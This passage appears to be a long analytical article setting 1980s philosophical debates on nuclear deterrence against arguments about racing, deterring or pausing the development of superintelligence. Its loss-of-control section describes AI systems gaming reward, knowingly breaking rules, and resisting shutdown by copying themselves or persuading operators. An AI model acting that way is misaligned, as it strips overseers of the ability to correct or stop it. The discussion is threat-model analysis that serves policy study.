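# Racing, deterring or pausing: nuclear deterrence arguments applied to advanced AI

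## The nuclear choice and the AI choice

Nuclear deterrence is the practice of preventing an attack by threatening to answer it with nuclear weapons. More generally, deterrence means preventing an act by making a rival expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. The United States and the Soviet Union practised nuclear deterrence against each other for most of the Cold War, each accepting some chance of nuclear war in return for protection from the other. In the 1980s some philosophers asked whether accepting that risk was defensible, and compared it with giving up nuclear weapons unilaterally. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) now make arguments of much the same form about whether states should race to build systems far more capable than people, deter their rivals from building them, or stop.

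### Deterrence or disarmament

The philosopher Gregory Kavka (1987), in *Moral Paradoxes of Nuclear Deterrence*, described the balance of terror as one superpower sees it. The state regards the threat of retaliation as its only reliable protection against a nuclear attack, or against nuclear blackmail that leads to its rival dominating the world. It is confident that the threat will work if it intends to carry it out, but spies or leaks would probably expose a bluff. It also knows that retaliation would kill many millions of innocent civilians and might put enough fallout and dust into the atmosphere to destroy the human race. The state therefore relies on a threat that it would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out.

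The alternative was unilateral disarmament, in which one state gives up its nuclear weapons whatever its rival does, though it could keep its conventional forces. Mutual disarmament was plainly more attractive, but neither government could bring it about alone. The philosophers therefore concentrated on the two policies that a single state could adopt, and on three broad outcomes.

| | The status quo continues | The rival dominates | Nuclear war |
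|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep nuclear deterrence** | Likely for as long as the threat of retaliation works | Unlikely | Possible, with both sides firing |
| **Disarm alone** | Possible, if the rival holds back | More likely than under deterrence | Possible, with only the rival able to fire |

The difficult comparison is between diagonally opposite cells of the table. A state that keeps its weapons runs some risk of a two-sided nuclear war, the worst outcome. If it disarms alone, it risks falling under its rival's power, which would be a lesser but lasting disaster. Most participants thought this second outcome was the more likely of the two.

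Public debate often reduced this to whether it was better to be "red" or dead. Jefferson McMahan (1986), in *Nuclear Deterrence and Future Generations*, objected that a policy only changes the chances of Soviet domination and nuclear war, rather than deciding between them, so the size of each change matters as well as how bad each outcome would be. Philosophers who accepted this still disagreed about deterrence. McMahan judged disarmament better than deterrence as the superpowers then practised it, as did Douglas Lackey (1985) in *Immoral Risks*, while Kavka defended forming the intention to retaliate.

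### Superintelligence and the three policies

Superintelligence is AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. It goes beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which would perform most such tasks at least as well as the most competent people. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that a superintelligent system might be as far ahead of humans as humans are of frogs or fieldmice.

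The step from AGI to superintelligence could be short. AI systems that help with AI research speed up the design of their successors, which then help more, and the same loop could extend to the design and manufacture of chips. Researchers call a rapid version of this process an intelligence explosion. Rendall and colleagues think its early stages are arguably already visible in the work of AI coding agents. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas must go through procurement and production before they change anything, which would slow the effects on economies and armies.

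Loss of control is an outcome in which advanced AI pursues goals its makers cannot correct, which at worst could lead to human extinction. The worry starts with training, in which developers reward behaviour that looks right. The reward is only a proxy for what they want, and capable systems often find unintended ways to earn it. Rendall and colleagues point to current systems that knowingly break rules to earn reward. Many different goals can also produce the same good behaviour in training, so developers may find out which goal they have instilled only when the system meets circumstances that training did not cover.

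Such a system could harm people without being hostile, for instance by using up resources they depend on. Stephen Hawking compared it to an engineer who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric plant but bears the ants no malice. People could not count on switching the system off, because a shutdown would defeat almost any goal it had. A superintelligent system could copy itself across the internet or persuade its operators to leave it running. It remains uncertain whether its goals would conflict with human ones, and Rendall and colleagues do not treat any of these scenarios as inevitable.

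The nuclear comparison is already imperfect here. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute, a research centre at the US military academy at West Point, nuclear security ultimately means controlling people, through chains of command, locks and treaties. AI safety also requires control over a system that might outwit its creators. A warhead has no aims of its own, so nuclear strategists never had to ask whether their arsenal would pursue aims that differed from theirs.

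A state might run such a risk, on the usual account, because the first to build superintelligence might gain decisive power over everyone else. If AI improves itself quickly, a lead of some months could become a very large gap in capability. The leading state might then disable its rival's command systems through cyberattack. It might also find and destroy the submarines and mobile missile launchers that the rival's nuclear deterrent depends on, or build an impenetrable missile defence. The rival would lose the means of retaliation that kept the Cold War balance in place and would face domination, which here means an adversary's lasting power over one's own state, whether by nuclear threat or by superior AI.

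It is unclear how likely this is. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a game-theoretic model of the race, assumes that the first state with an obedient AGI dominates the second absolutely, but there are good reasons to doubt this. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against superintelligence, and others expect espionage to erode any lead. The Modern War Institute essay adds that general-purpose technologies such as electricity took years or decades to spread through economies, and that a state's ability to absorb a technology has often been more important than inventing it. The size of the lead matters for policy because, in the model in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race* (2026), the smaller the winner's advantage, the less harmful loss of control has to be for a mutual pause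 to be stable.

States that take these possibilities seriously have three broad policies open to them:

- **Racing** means developing superintelligence as fast as possible so that a rival does not get it first.
- **Deterring** means threatening to sabotage a rival's project, by cyberattack or by strikes on its data centres, so that the rival does not make the attempt. The best-known version is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM).
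- **Pausing** means stopping the development of superintelligence, either alone (a unilateral pause) or under an agreement that binds the rival too (a mutual pause).

The nuclear and AI choices look alike because both are between a smaller chance of a worse disaster and a larger chance of a lesser one. With nuclear weapons, the worse disaster is nuclear war, which a country risks by keeping its arsenal, and the lesser one is domination, which it risks by disarming alone. With AI, racing risks loss of control, and pausing alone risks domination by a rival that did not pause.

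The resemblance depends on loss of control being the less likely of the two AI disasters, which many people would dispute. Someone who thinks a race would probably end in loss of control faces no such dilemma, because racing would then risk the disaster that is both worse and more likely. The policies also do not match exactly. Unilateral disarmament at least rules out a two-sided nuclear exchange, but a state that pauses AI development alone leaves its rival free to build superintelligence and lose control of it. Nuclear deterrence also aims to stop a rival from using weapons it already has, while the threat of sabotage aims to stop it from acquiring the technology at all.

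Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who proposed MAIM, draw the parallel themselves. They recall the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" in a passage that Rendall and colleagues quote. They warn that similar reasoning could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit percentage risk of losing control of AI because falling behind a rival seems unacceptable.

### Choosing with and without probabilities

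The standard rule for choosing between uncertain prospects is to maximise expected utility. One takes the value of each possible outcome of an option, multiplies it by the probability of that outcome given the option, and adds up the results:

EU(option) = sum over all outcomes of (probability of the outcome × utility of the outcome)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* illustrates the rule with someone deciding whether to take an umbrella on a long walk. The probability of rain is 0.6. Taking the umbrella has a utility of 5 whatever the weather, because the walker stays dry but has to carry it. Leaving it at home has a utility of 0 if the walker gets wet and 10 if the walker stays dry with free hands, so its expected utility is (0.6 × 0) + (0.4 × 10) = 4. The walker should therefore take the umbrella.

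Now suppose the values are 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and unencumbered. The walker still ranks the three outcomes in the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of (0.6 × 2) + (0.4 × 8) = 4.4, against 4 for taking it, which reverses the advice. The calculation therefore depends on how much worse one outcome is than another, as well as on which is worse, and that is hard to measure when the outcomes are foreign domination and the destruction of most of humanity.

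Maximin is a simpler rule that selects the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. The worst outcome for a walker without an umbrella is getting wet, while for a walker with one it is having to carry it. Under maximin, the walker takes the umbrella on either set of values, even if the chance of rain is one in a thousand. The rule requires only a ranking of the outcomes, which makes it tempting when probabilities are unavailable.

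Maximin's indifference to probability is also the main objection to it. In *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, the economist John Harsanyi (1975) pointed out that anyone who took maximin seriously could never cross a street, because a car might hit them, or drive over a bridge, because it might collapse. He thought it extremely irrational to let one's conduct depend wholly on an unlikely misfortune, however small one thinks its probability is. Harsanyi granted that maximin sometimes leads to sensible decisions, but argued that it does so only where maximizing expected utility would lead to a choice about as good.

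Harsanyi was criticising the philosopher John Rawls, who had used maximin in a thought experiment about people choosing the basic rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. The two disagreed partly about what those people know. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) explains, Rawls assumed that they have no idea how likely they are to end up in any given position. Harsanyi assumed that the probability equals the share of the population in that position, so someone choosing a society in which a fifth of the people are migrant workers has a 20 per cent chance of becoming one. The case for looking only at the worst outcome is much weaker when people know such probabilities.

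Decision theorists say a decision is made "under risk" when the relevant probabilities are available, and "under uncertainty" when some or all of them are not. Sven Ove Hansson (2009), in *From the casino to the jungle*, compares decisions under risk to roulette, where the gambler can work out the odds, and decisions under uncertainty to entering a jungle that may contain unknown dangers. He thinks life is usually more like the jungle, and that analysts too often proceed as if they were in the casino.

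Strictly speaking, only textbook cases with fair dice or coins involve fully known probabilities, and most real decisions fall somewhere between known and unknown. Engineers can treat the failure rate of a familiar component as known because they have a long record of its use. For a new type of component, they have only experts' estimates, which they must keep revising. The probabilities of nuclear war between superpowers and of losing control over superintelligence can likewise only be estimated, since neither has ever happened.

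Experts can still put a number on either event. Many expected utility theorists take a probability to be a person's degree of belief, so the calculation doesn't require a record of past frequencies. But well-informed people disagree widely about how likely such events are, and some may find that no single figure expresses what they think. A companion entry in the same encyclopedia, *Rivals to Expected Utility* (2022), lists imprecise probabilities among four major challenges to the theory. A government can do the calculation with one expert's figure, but it still doesn't know the odds if other experts would give a much higher or lower one.

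## How philosophers compared deterrence and disarmament without knowing the odds

Philosophers judging deterrence could only estimate the odds of nuclear war, but they could not ignore them. Kavka's defence of nuclear threats depended on those odds. He held that a state may form the intention to retaliate, even when retaliating would be wrong, if the intention will very likely prevent an extremely harmful and unjust attack. A utilitarian assessment, which weighs the good and harm to everyone affected, must also substantially favour forming the intention. Kavka acknowledged that he still had to show that nuclear deterrence met this second condition.

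Kavka and Lackey disagreed about how much risk a state may run. Lackey thought that the acceptable risk of a threat failing depends on how grave the retaliation would be, so a nuclear state must be "nearly certain" of success. Kavka answered that the acceptable risk also depends on how grave the attack being deterred would be, so less than near certainty might be enough. To settle this, they needed consequentialist arguments, which judge policies by their outcomes and how likely those outcomes are.

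### Lackey's factor of fifteen

Lackey made his case in a 1982 article, "Missiles and Morals", and restated it in 1985. He compared the most likely kind of nuclear war under American deterrence, which was two-sided, with the most likely kind after the United States disarmed alone, which was a one-sided Soviet attack. He argued that the two-sided war would cause at least fifteen times as many casualties. If lives lost are the main measure of a nuclear policy, deterrence is the better choice only if its war is more than fifteen times less likely:

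15 × P(two-sided war under deterrence) < P(one-sided attack after disarmament)

A gap of that order is plausible because a two-sided war draws on both arsenals and kills people in both countries, while an attacker who fears no retaliation can stop as soon as the victim gives in. Lackey did not have to estimate either probability, only to judge their ratio. He did not believe that war was fifteen times less likely under deterrence, so he concluded that deterrence failed on utilitarian grounds.

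Deterrence fails the test whenever the chance of a two-sided war is above one in fifteen, or about 6.7 per cent, even if disarmament would make an attack certain.

In *Moral philosophy and nuclear deterrence*, a review of a book by the philosopher Anthony Kenny, Lackey (1986) imagined a Retaliation Machine that would cut the chance of an attack on a state from 90 per cent to 10 per cent. He thought many people would find it permissible to build the machine if retaliation did not add substantially to the number of deaths. But if, for example, a one-sided attack would kill N people and retaliation would multiply the deaths by fifteen, the machine would raise the expected number of deaths from 0.9N to 0.1 × 15N = 1.5N, even though it would prevent eight out of nine attacks.

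This way of counting treats a small chance of many deaths as equal to the certain death of a few. Lackey defended the equivalence with the case of a dictator who offers 100 people a choice between the death of one of them, drawn by lot, and a one per cent chance that all of them die. Each person runs a one per cent risk either way, so self-interest gives them little reason to prefer either option. The case is less convincing for whole populations. If all 100 die, nobody is left to carry on what the group was doing, and McMahan gave that kind of loss a good deal of weight.

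Lackey compared deterrence with driving to show how bad the odds were. He supposed that American drivers kill 20,000 people a year, and that a nuclear winter, in which smoke from burning cities blocks the sunlight, would kill 200 million people outside the United States. At that rate, driving would take 10,000 years to kill as many people. He asked whether anyone could believe that superpower deterrence would last that long without a catastrophe. Rendall (2022) likewise argues that states cannot sustain deterrence indefinitely, and that those who now have nuclear weapons get most of the benefit, while future generations bear much of the expected harm. Both arguments give good reason to think deterrence is dangerous, but rejecting it on consequentialist grounds also requires showing that unilateral disarmament is less dangerous.

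Russell Hardin, a political scientist, challenged Lackey on this point in 1983 and stressed the difference between unilateral and mutual disarmament. If both superpowers disarm, neither can attack or blackmail the other with nuclear weapons, so both war and domination become less likely. If only one disarms, its rival keeps an arsenal and no longer has to fear nuclear retaliation. A good argument for mutual disarmament therefore does not by itself justify disarming alone.

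Hardin also suggested to McMahan two ways unilateral disarmament might lead to a nuclear attack. The Soviet Union might strike the United States to stop it from rearming, or might strike China once it no longer feared an American response. McMahan replied that preventing rearmament would mean destroying all the many nuclear reactors in the United States, which would spread vast amounts of fallout around the world. He also thought the damage to its reputation deterred the Soviet Union from striking China more than the remote prospect of American retaliation did. This second reply is rather weak, although China's own nuclear weapons were also a deterrent. Hardin's point about China matters because Kavka and Lackey both simplified the problem to two superpowers, but a third country could suffer from a superpower's choice.

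Kavka published doubts about Lackey's argument in the same year. Counting deaths also leaves out most of what deterrence's defenders feared, since a state that gives in to nuclear blackmail may lose its independence without losing many lives. Lackey considered blackmail elsewhere but still put lives first. He replied to both critics in *Disarmament Revisited* (1983) and held to his conclusion when he restated the argument two years later.

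### Kavka's Disaster Avoidance Principle

Kavka counted both nuclear war and domination as disasters. In a 1980 paper that he later turned into a chapter of his book, he called the superpower's state of knowledge "two-dimensional uncertainty". In the definition McMahan quotes, the chooser has no reliable figures for the relevant utilities and probabilities but is confident about how to rank them. A leader in this position knows that war is worse than domination, and that war under deterrence is less likely than domination after disarmament, but doesn't know by how much in either case.

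Kavka saw difficulties in applying either of the usual rules to such a choice. Expected utility requires quantities that the leader lacks, and the rankings the leader does have fit cases with opposite answers. Suppose, for simplicity, that each policy risks only one disaster. If war is twice as bad as domination but one-fifth as likely, deterrence has the better expected outcome, but if war is ten times as bad and half as likely, disarmament does.

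A leader who followed maximin would disarm, to rule out a two-sided nuclear war. But this would ignore the fact, as Kavka saw it, that war is the less likely disaster. Sinnott-Armstrong (1990), in *The Ethics of the Bomb*, made the same complaint about any comparison of only the best and worst cases. He wanted a principle that uses the information people have while respecting the limits of what they can know.

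Thinking only about the worst case can also make that case more likely. In *Getting on the Road to Peace*, Narveson (1985) imagined treating his good friend Bill as a possible murderer, hiding the cutlery and edging towards the door whenever Bill came near. Bill would then have reason to become suspicious and afraid too. Narveson thought that Western governments had prepared for the worst the Soviet Union might do, and that the Soviet Union had responded in kind. This problem applies to every method of choosing discussed here, because a rival's intentions depend partly on which policy a state adopts.

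Kavka proposed the Disaster Avoidance Principle instead. Under two-dimensional uncertainty, he argued, it is rational to choose the option with the lowest total probability of any disaster. When all the disasters are terrible, the chooser should above all try to escape every one of them. A chooser can apply the principle using what is known about probabilities, without measuring how bad each outcome would be. Kavka judged that deterrence offered the better chance of avoiding both war and domination, and concluded that it was permissible on utilitarian grounds.

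He accepted a limit on the principle. In a passage that McMahan quotes, he wrote that if nuclear war is highly probable even under deterrence, avoiding disaster is "a rather forlorn hope", and keeping the disaster small becomes much more important. The case for deterrence therefore depends on a low absolute chance of war as well as on the comparison with domination.

The principle also has a problem that no estimate of the odds can solve. Its recommendation depends on which outcomes count as disasters, and all disasters count equally, whether human extinction or fifty years of foreign rule. If the leader regards foreign rule as a grave misfortune but not a disaster, the principle may favour disarmament. It is hard to see why a small change in how one classifies foreign rule should have such a large effect on whether to risk destroying civilisation.

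Philosophers have since found related problems in the precautionary principle, a family of rules that give priority to avoiding catastrophe. Stefánsson (2018) proved in *On the Limits of the Precautionary Principle* that two plausible versions are hard to reconcile with accepting any trade-off between catastrophic risks and ordinary goods. Kavka's principle, if applied strictly, has the same problem, because no benefit, however large, could then justify even a slight increase in the total chance of disaster. *Deep uncertainty and incommensurability* extends similar impossibility results to cases where nobody can measure the probabilities or compare the values.

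Kavka compared unilateral disarmament with minimum deterrence, which he considered far better than what the superpowers were doing at the time. McMahan attacked the existing policy but explicitly left open whether a minimal deterrent might be better than either that policy or disarmament. He described this as deterring only nuclear attack, with the smallest arsenal that would do so. Kavka and McMahan disagreed about how to choose under uncertainty, but their practical conclusions are closer than they first appear.

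### McMahan's case for disarmament

McMahan built his argument from numbered premises. The first group compares how bad nuclear war and Soviet domination would be for different sets of people. Premise 1a, which concerns future generations, is the most distinctive, and McMahan defended it last. Premise 1b is that war would be worse for people in the United States and allied countries. Most of them would probably die in a war, whereas most people then living under Soviet rule seemed to find their lives worth living. Anyone who preferred death to Soviet rule could still choose it, but people who wanted to live could not choose to survive a nuclear war. Survivors would also be unlikely to keep the freedoms they had fought for, since any government that emerged after the war would almost inevitably be authoritarian.

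Premise 1c extends the comparison to the Soviet Union, its allies and countries outside the conflict. War would be worse for the Soviets and their allies. Neutral countries would suffer fallout, environmental damage and economic collapse, and most of their people might not survive. Soviet domination might make less difference to some of them than Western readers assumed. McMahan asked whether one would rather be a dissident in communist Poland or in Iran under the American-backed Shah.

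From these claims he drew premise 2, that preventing nuclear war is considerably more important than preventing Soviet domination. The greater the difference in importance, the more added risk of domination people should accept for a given reduction in the risk of war, even if nobody can state the exact trade-off.

Premise 3 concerns the existing policy, deterrence. McMahan granted that it was very likely to prevent Soviet domination, but thought it had a significant chance of leading to nuclear war within about thirty years. Each side was building weapons accurate enough to destroy the other's missiles, which gave both an incentive to strike first. Competition in research produced new and more destabilising technologies. False alarms were frequent, and one might convince a government that it was under attack and lead it to launch. The superpowers' example encouraged other countries to acquire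 nuclear weapons, and deterrence kept up the fear and hatred that made war more likely.

McMahan's argument strictly required only that disarmament would make war less likely. But if the chance of war under deterrence were already tiny, disarmament could not reduce it by much. It could still raise the chance of domination considerably, because that chance was low to begin with. McMahan's argument therefore depended on the existing danger of war being substantial, much as Kavka's depended on it being small.

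His premise 4 is that abandoning nuclear weapons for a non-nuclear defence would reduce the chance of war, without raising the chance of domination by significantly more. Disarmament would remove both the American ability to strike first and the main Soviet reason for doing so. A missile fired accidentally by the Soviets could no longer provoke American retaliation. Unilateral disarmament might also make the Soviets feel safer and reduce their own arsenal, which could bring mutual disarmament closer. Someone who thinks the Soviets would have exploited their advantage will expect the opposite, and Hardin's distinction does not settle who is right.

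Critics can object that without the threat of retaliation, the Soviet Union could use nuclear weapons to force a surrender. McMahan answered partly by defining nuclear war as an extensive and widely destructive use of nuclear weapons. One or two strikes intended to coerce the United States would not qualify, so he counted them among the possible harms of domination. That is a legitimate way to organise the comparison, but it makes war less likely only by making domination worse, so the danger of coercion remains.

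McMahan also gave reasons to think that blackmail would be unattractive. It would almost certainly provoke the United States to rearm, and might frighten other countries into building nuclear weapons to use against the Soviet Union. Even a successful blackmailer would have to govern a large and hostile country. But he conceded that the size of the increase in the risk of domination was "a matter of speculation". This makes premise 4 the weakest part of the argument, because the conclusion depends on the size of the change in risk as well as its direction.

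Premise 5 is that the other bad effects of disarmament would not be bad enough to change the conclusion. The most serious is conventional war, since the danger of nuclear escalation helped to discourage a Soviet invasion of Western Europe. McMahan thought NATO could deter an invasion with conventional defences strong enough to defeat it. Its European members could afford them, because their combined output was substantially greater than the Warsaw Pact's. He added that if modern conventional war is almost as terrible as nuclear war, as some supporters of deterrence maintained, the prospect of it should also deter an attacker.

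Under McMahan's premise 6, a policy is better if it reduces the probability of a very bad outcome, even if it makes a significantly less bad outcome more likely. This holds as long as the increase in probability is not significantly greater than the reduction and other harmful effects do not outweigh the benefit. McMahan concludes (7) that unilateral disarmament combined with a non-nuclear defence would be better than the existing policy of deterrence.

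### Future generations

The remaining premise is that nuclear war would be worse for future generations than Soviet domination. A war might end the human race. McMahan wrote the essay in 1983, when most scientists thought this unlikely, and he later added that research on nuclear winter had shown the danger to be much greater than people had suspected. But he thought the premise would hold even if humanity survived, because a large war would leave fewer people, and their lives would be worse.

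One objection is that people who never exist lose nothing, so concern for future people's interests gives us a reason to spare them Soviet rule if they exist, but no reason to ensure that they exist. McMahan replied with an argument from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Soviet domination would change who met whom and when they had children, so eventually no one alive would have been born without it. If their lives were worth living, domination would not have made them worse off. Any reason to prevent it that concerns these future people must therefore be impersonal, based on how good the future is rather than on harm to particular people. McMahan argued that, from that point of view, ensuring that people with worthwhile lives exist matters more than sparing them a domination that would not last forever.

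He then argued that we have some moral reason to create people whose lives would be worth living. Most of us think it would be wrong to create someone whose life would be worse than no life at all, because we would be harming that person. But if creating a miserable person harms them, creating a happy person must benefit them, and we have some moral reason to benefit people.

This is controversial, because many people think an act can be wrong only if it is bad for somebody, and a happy person we fail to create doesn't exist to be harmed. McMahan answered with another example from Parfit. Suppose a government can adopt a policy that slightly benefits people now alive but greatly lowers the quality of life in the distant future. Like Soviet domination, the policy would affect who was born. The people living in the worse future would have lives worth living and would not otherwise have existed,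 so the policy would not have been bad for them. Most of us still think the policy would be wrong, and if we are right, an act can be wrong without being bad for anybody.

The reason to create happy people doesn't fully explain why extinction is so terrible. Failing to settle a second planet might deny life to as many people, but few would consider it an equal tragedy. McMahan pointed out that extinction would also end the development of human culture and take away the meaning of many present activities. He acknowledged that valuing additional lives might commit him to preferring an enormous population with barely worthwhile lives to a smaller and much happier one. He thought he could avoid this by giving priority to the quality of life, but he only sketched how.

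Readers who reject the argument about creating people can still accept that the end of human culture would be a loss far beyond the deaths of those now living. McMahan used the same concern to answer the view that citizens who would risk their lives for their country should also accept the risk of nuclear war. People who are willing to die on the assumption that others will survive may not all be willing to risk everyone's death.

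### McMahan's reply to Kavka

McMahan had to explain why his premise 6 was a better guide than the Disaster Avoidance Principle. Kavka had relied on the judgement that war under deterrence was less likely than domination after disarmament. McMahan doubted this, but argued that it would not be enough even if it were true, because the comparison has to include both risks under each policy. A state that keeps its weapons may still fall under its rival's domination, and a state that disarms may still suffer a nuclear war.

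Kavka's comparison settles the matter only if war after disarmament is at least as likely as domination under deterrence. If war is less likely, the difference could cancel out the advantage Kavka claimed for deterrence, and someone without reliable figures cannot know whether it does. McMahan thought war might well be the less likely of the two. He expected nuclear war to be very unlikely after disarmament, while supporters of deterrence themselves warned that small American weaknesses could let the Soviets coerce a surrender.

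Four invented probabilities show how this works. Suppose that war and domination are mutually exclusive over the period in question.

| | Nuclear war | Domination | Either disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Keep deterrence** | 10% | 1% | 11% |
| **Disarm alone** | 1% | 30% | 31% |

Under Kavka's principle, the state should keep its weapons, because the chance of disaster is 11 per cent under deterrence and 31 per cent after disarmament. If the chance of domination rose to 5 per cent under deterrence and fell to 12 per cent after disarmament, the total chance of disaster would be 15 per cent for deterrence and 13 per cent for disarmament. The same principle would then favour disarming, even though war under deterrence, at 10 per cent, would still be less likely than domination after disarmament.

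Expected utility can give a different answer from Kavka's principle even with the original figures. Let domination have a cost of 1, and let war be k times as bad. The expected cost of each policy is then:

Deterrence: (0.10 × k) + (0.01 × 1)

Disarmament: (0.01 × k) + (0.30 × 1)

The two are equal when 0.09k = 0.29, so k is about 3.2. This is the break-even ratio, or how many times worse one disaster must be than another for the two policies to come out equal. If war is more than about 3.2 times as bad as domination, disarmament has the better expected outcome. A quicker way to find the ratio is to divide the rise in the chance of domination by the fall in the chance of war:

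(30 − 1) ÷ (10 − 1) = 29 ÷ 9 ≈ 3.2

McMahan's premise 6 compares the same two changes. It applies most clearly when the rise is not much larger than the fall, so that the break-even ratio is close to one. In this example the rise is more than three times the fall, so the premise exactly as he stated it may not support the conclusion that the state should disarm. His broader claim is that people should tolerate a larger rise the worse war is by comparison, and this does support disarming if war is bad enough.

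The calculation assumes that a one-sided attack after disarmament would be as bad as a two-sided war. If it is only a fifteenth as bad, as Lackey's casualty comparison suggests, the break-even ratio falls to about 2.9. The chance of war under deterrence affects the ratio much more. If that chance is 2 per cent rather than 10, disarmament reduces it by only one percentage point, and the break-even ratio rises to 29.

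Kavka could reply that nobody can measure how bad war and domination are. McMahan raised a related problem in *Deterrence and Deontology*, where he asked how to compare sacrificing some people's lives with preserving the liberty and independence of others. But the break-even ratio makes the task easier, because if a ratio above 3.2 is enough, there is no need to decide whether nuclear war is 50 or 500 times as bad as domination.

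It also shows the main weakness of the Disaster Avoidance Principle. Suppose that war would cause human extinction and is a thousand times as bad as domination. With the figures in the table, the expected harm from deterrence is about 100, against about 10 for disarmament. Kavka's principle still favours deterrence, because the total probabilities have not changed. This makes the principle difficult to defend when one disaster could be so much worse than the other.

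Kavka's position has some merit at the other extreme. McMahan granted that if domination were almost certain after disarmament, keeping deterrence might be rational even if disarming did not raise the chance of domination by significantly more than it reduced the chance of war. Deterrence might then offer the only real hope of avoiding both disasters.

### Goodin's objection to relying on the odds

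The political theorist Robert Goodin thought such probabilities were too unreliable to act on. Goodin (1995) argued in *Nuclear disarmament as a moral certainty*, first published in 1985, that strategists had given up looking for certainty even where they could reasonably find it. He rejected the conventional view that, because no deterrent is perfect, states must live with nuclear uncertainty and can only try to make war less likely. A government practising deterrence has to bet on how leaders will behave in crises unlike any in the past. If it gives up its nuclear weapons, it need not estimate the chance of a two-sided nuclear war, because it can no longer fight one.

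This argument is attractive, but it offers only limited certainty. A disarmed state could still suffer a nuclear attack or give in to blackmail, and these dangers remain even if nobody can estimate them. Disarming would not permanently rule out a two-sided war either. McMahan expected the disarmed state to try to rearm if its rival attempted blackmail. A government still needs some view of how likely each danger is to decide whether eliminating one is worth increasing another.

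Lackey criticised a similar argument in his review of Kenny's book. Kenny, who also opposed deterrence, maintained that nobody knew the probabilities. Lackey pointed out that this left Kenny without an answer to people who thought war quite unlikely under deterrence and a Soviet nuclear attack nearly certain without it. Lackey preferred to argue that those estimates were false. His approach seems right, since doubts about probabilities affect the case for disarmament as much as the case for deterrence. Sinnott-Armstrong likewise saw that both sides relied on uncertain assumptions about the consequences of their policies.

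According to *Nuclear war as a global catastrophic risk*, estimates of the likelihood of nuclear war rest largely on intuition and range from zero to certainty. Analysts often do not know whether a measure such as reducing arsenals would raise or lower the risk. Governments still have to manage the risk with the knowledge they have, because leaving policy unchanged is also a choice.

One response is to look for a decision that remains sound even if the estimates are badly wrong. Ben-Haim has developed a method for comparing deterrence options without assuming any probabilities. The chooser decides what outcome would be acceptable, then works out how wrong the estimates could be before each option failed to achieve it. An option that looks better on the best estimates may be less robust to error than its rival.

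The break-even ratio allows a similar but simpler check, as long as one is confident that disarmament would make war less likely. If disarmament would reduce the chance of war by 2 to 9 percentage points and increase the chance of domination by 10 to 60, the break-even ratio could be anywhere from about 1.1 to 30. Someone who thinks nuclear war is 50 times as bad as domination can then choose disarmament without better estimates of the odds, but someone who thinks it is five times as bad needs them before choosing either policy on this basis.

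## The case for racing

People who favour racing to superintelligence reason much as Kavka did about nuclear weapons. They accept some risk of the worse disaster, loss of control, because they think holding back would make domination by a rival too likely. Some go further and claim that if the right country wins with time to spare, loss of control also becomes less likely. If they are right, a state doesn't have to trade one danger against the other.

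### Where the argument comes from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an influential early case for racing in June 2024 in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay series *Situational Awareness*. He imagined superintelligence as billions of automated scientists and engineers that could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compared the result with the Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with far better technology destroyed more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks and lost 31. He thought a lead of one to three years on superintelligence could be as decisive.

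Aschenbrenner did not expect the United States to win by default. In 2024 he judged the best Chinese models no better than those of second-tier American laboratories, but he thought China could catch up once its government understood what was at stake. By his estimate, Huawei's AI chips gave only two to three times less performance per dollar than comparable Nvidia chips. In ten years, China had added about as much electricity capacity as the United States had in total. He thought it could steal whatever else it needed, including the weights of a finished model, the numbers that encode everything the model has learned.

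He saw little hope in a treaty. Arms control in the 1980s left each superpower with thousands of nuclear weapons, so a government that secretly built more would have gained very little. But a government that secretly restarted its AI programme might gain decisive power within months, and each side would expect the other to try.

Aschenbrenner proposed to reduce the danger of losing control of AI by getting far enough ahead to be able to slow down. A country with a two-year lead, unlike one with a two-month lead, could stop for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion to make its systems safer and still finish first. Once an American victory looked certain, the United States would offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs if China accepted rules on safety and proliferation.

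Official bodies in Washington also adopted the language of a race. In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to build AGI the first recommendation in its *2024 Report to Congress*. All 12 members approved the report. They described AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to the usual meaning of AGI. One member, Jacob Helberg, told Reuters that China was already racing towards AGI (Martina and Tong, 2024).

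The Trump administration declared in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI and had to win it, as it had won the space race. It said the country with the largest "AI ecosystem" would set global standards and gain economic and military benefits. A country could win that race without building superintelligence, so the plan is better evidence that the government wants to stay ahead than that it agrees with Aschenbrenner.

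By September 2026 the president and the heads of several leading laboratories openly disagreed about how fast to develop AI. Romoser, McGraw and Ramkumar (2026) reported in *Trump Sees Race Against China as Key Issue on AI Regulation* that Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google and Elon Musk all supported a coordinated slowdown. President Trump answered that critics were "bringing up things that won't happen" and that "whoever wins AI wins". A month earlier, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had stressed the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing down rivals, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. The executives who supported a coordinated slowdown could also believe, without contradiction, that anyone who slowed down alone would lose.

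Trump also said that winning would help to address AI's risks, according to AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development and says he doesn't* (2026). This sounds like Aschenbrenner's argument but leaves out an essential step. Aschenbrenner wanted a lead so that the United States could slow down at the critical moment, and a president who thinks the dangers won't happen has little reason to use it that way.

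### The premises and the probabilities they need

The full argument has four factual premises and one judgement of value.

| Premise | What has to be likely enough |
|---|---|
| A rival will build superintelligence anyway | The rival succeeds even if one's own state stops |
| The first to build it may dominate | A rival that gets there first keeps control of its system and gains lasting power over other states |
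| Racing can win | Racing makes one's own state much more likely to finish first |
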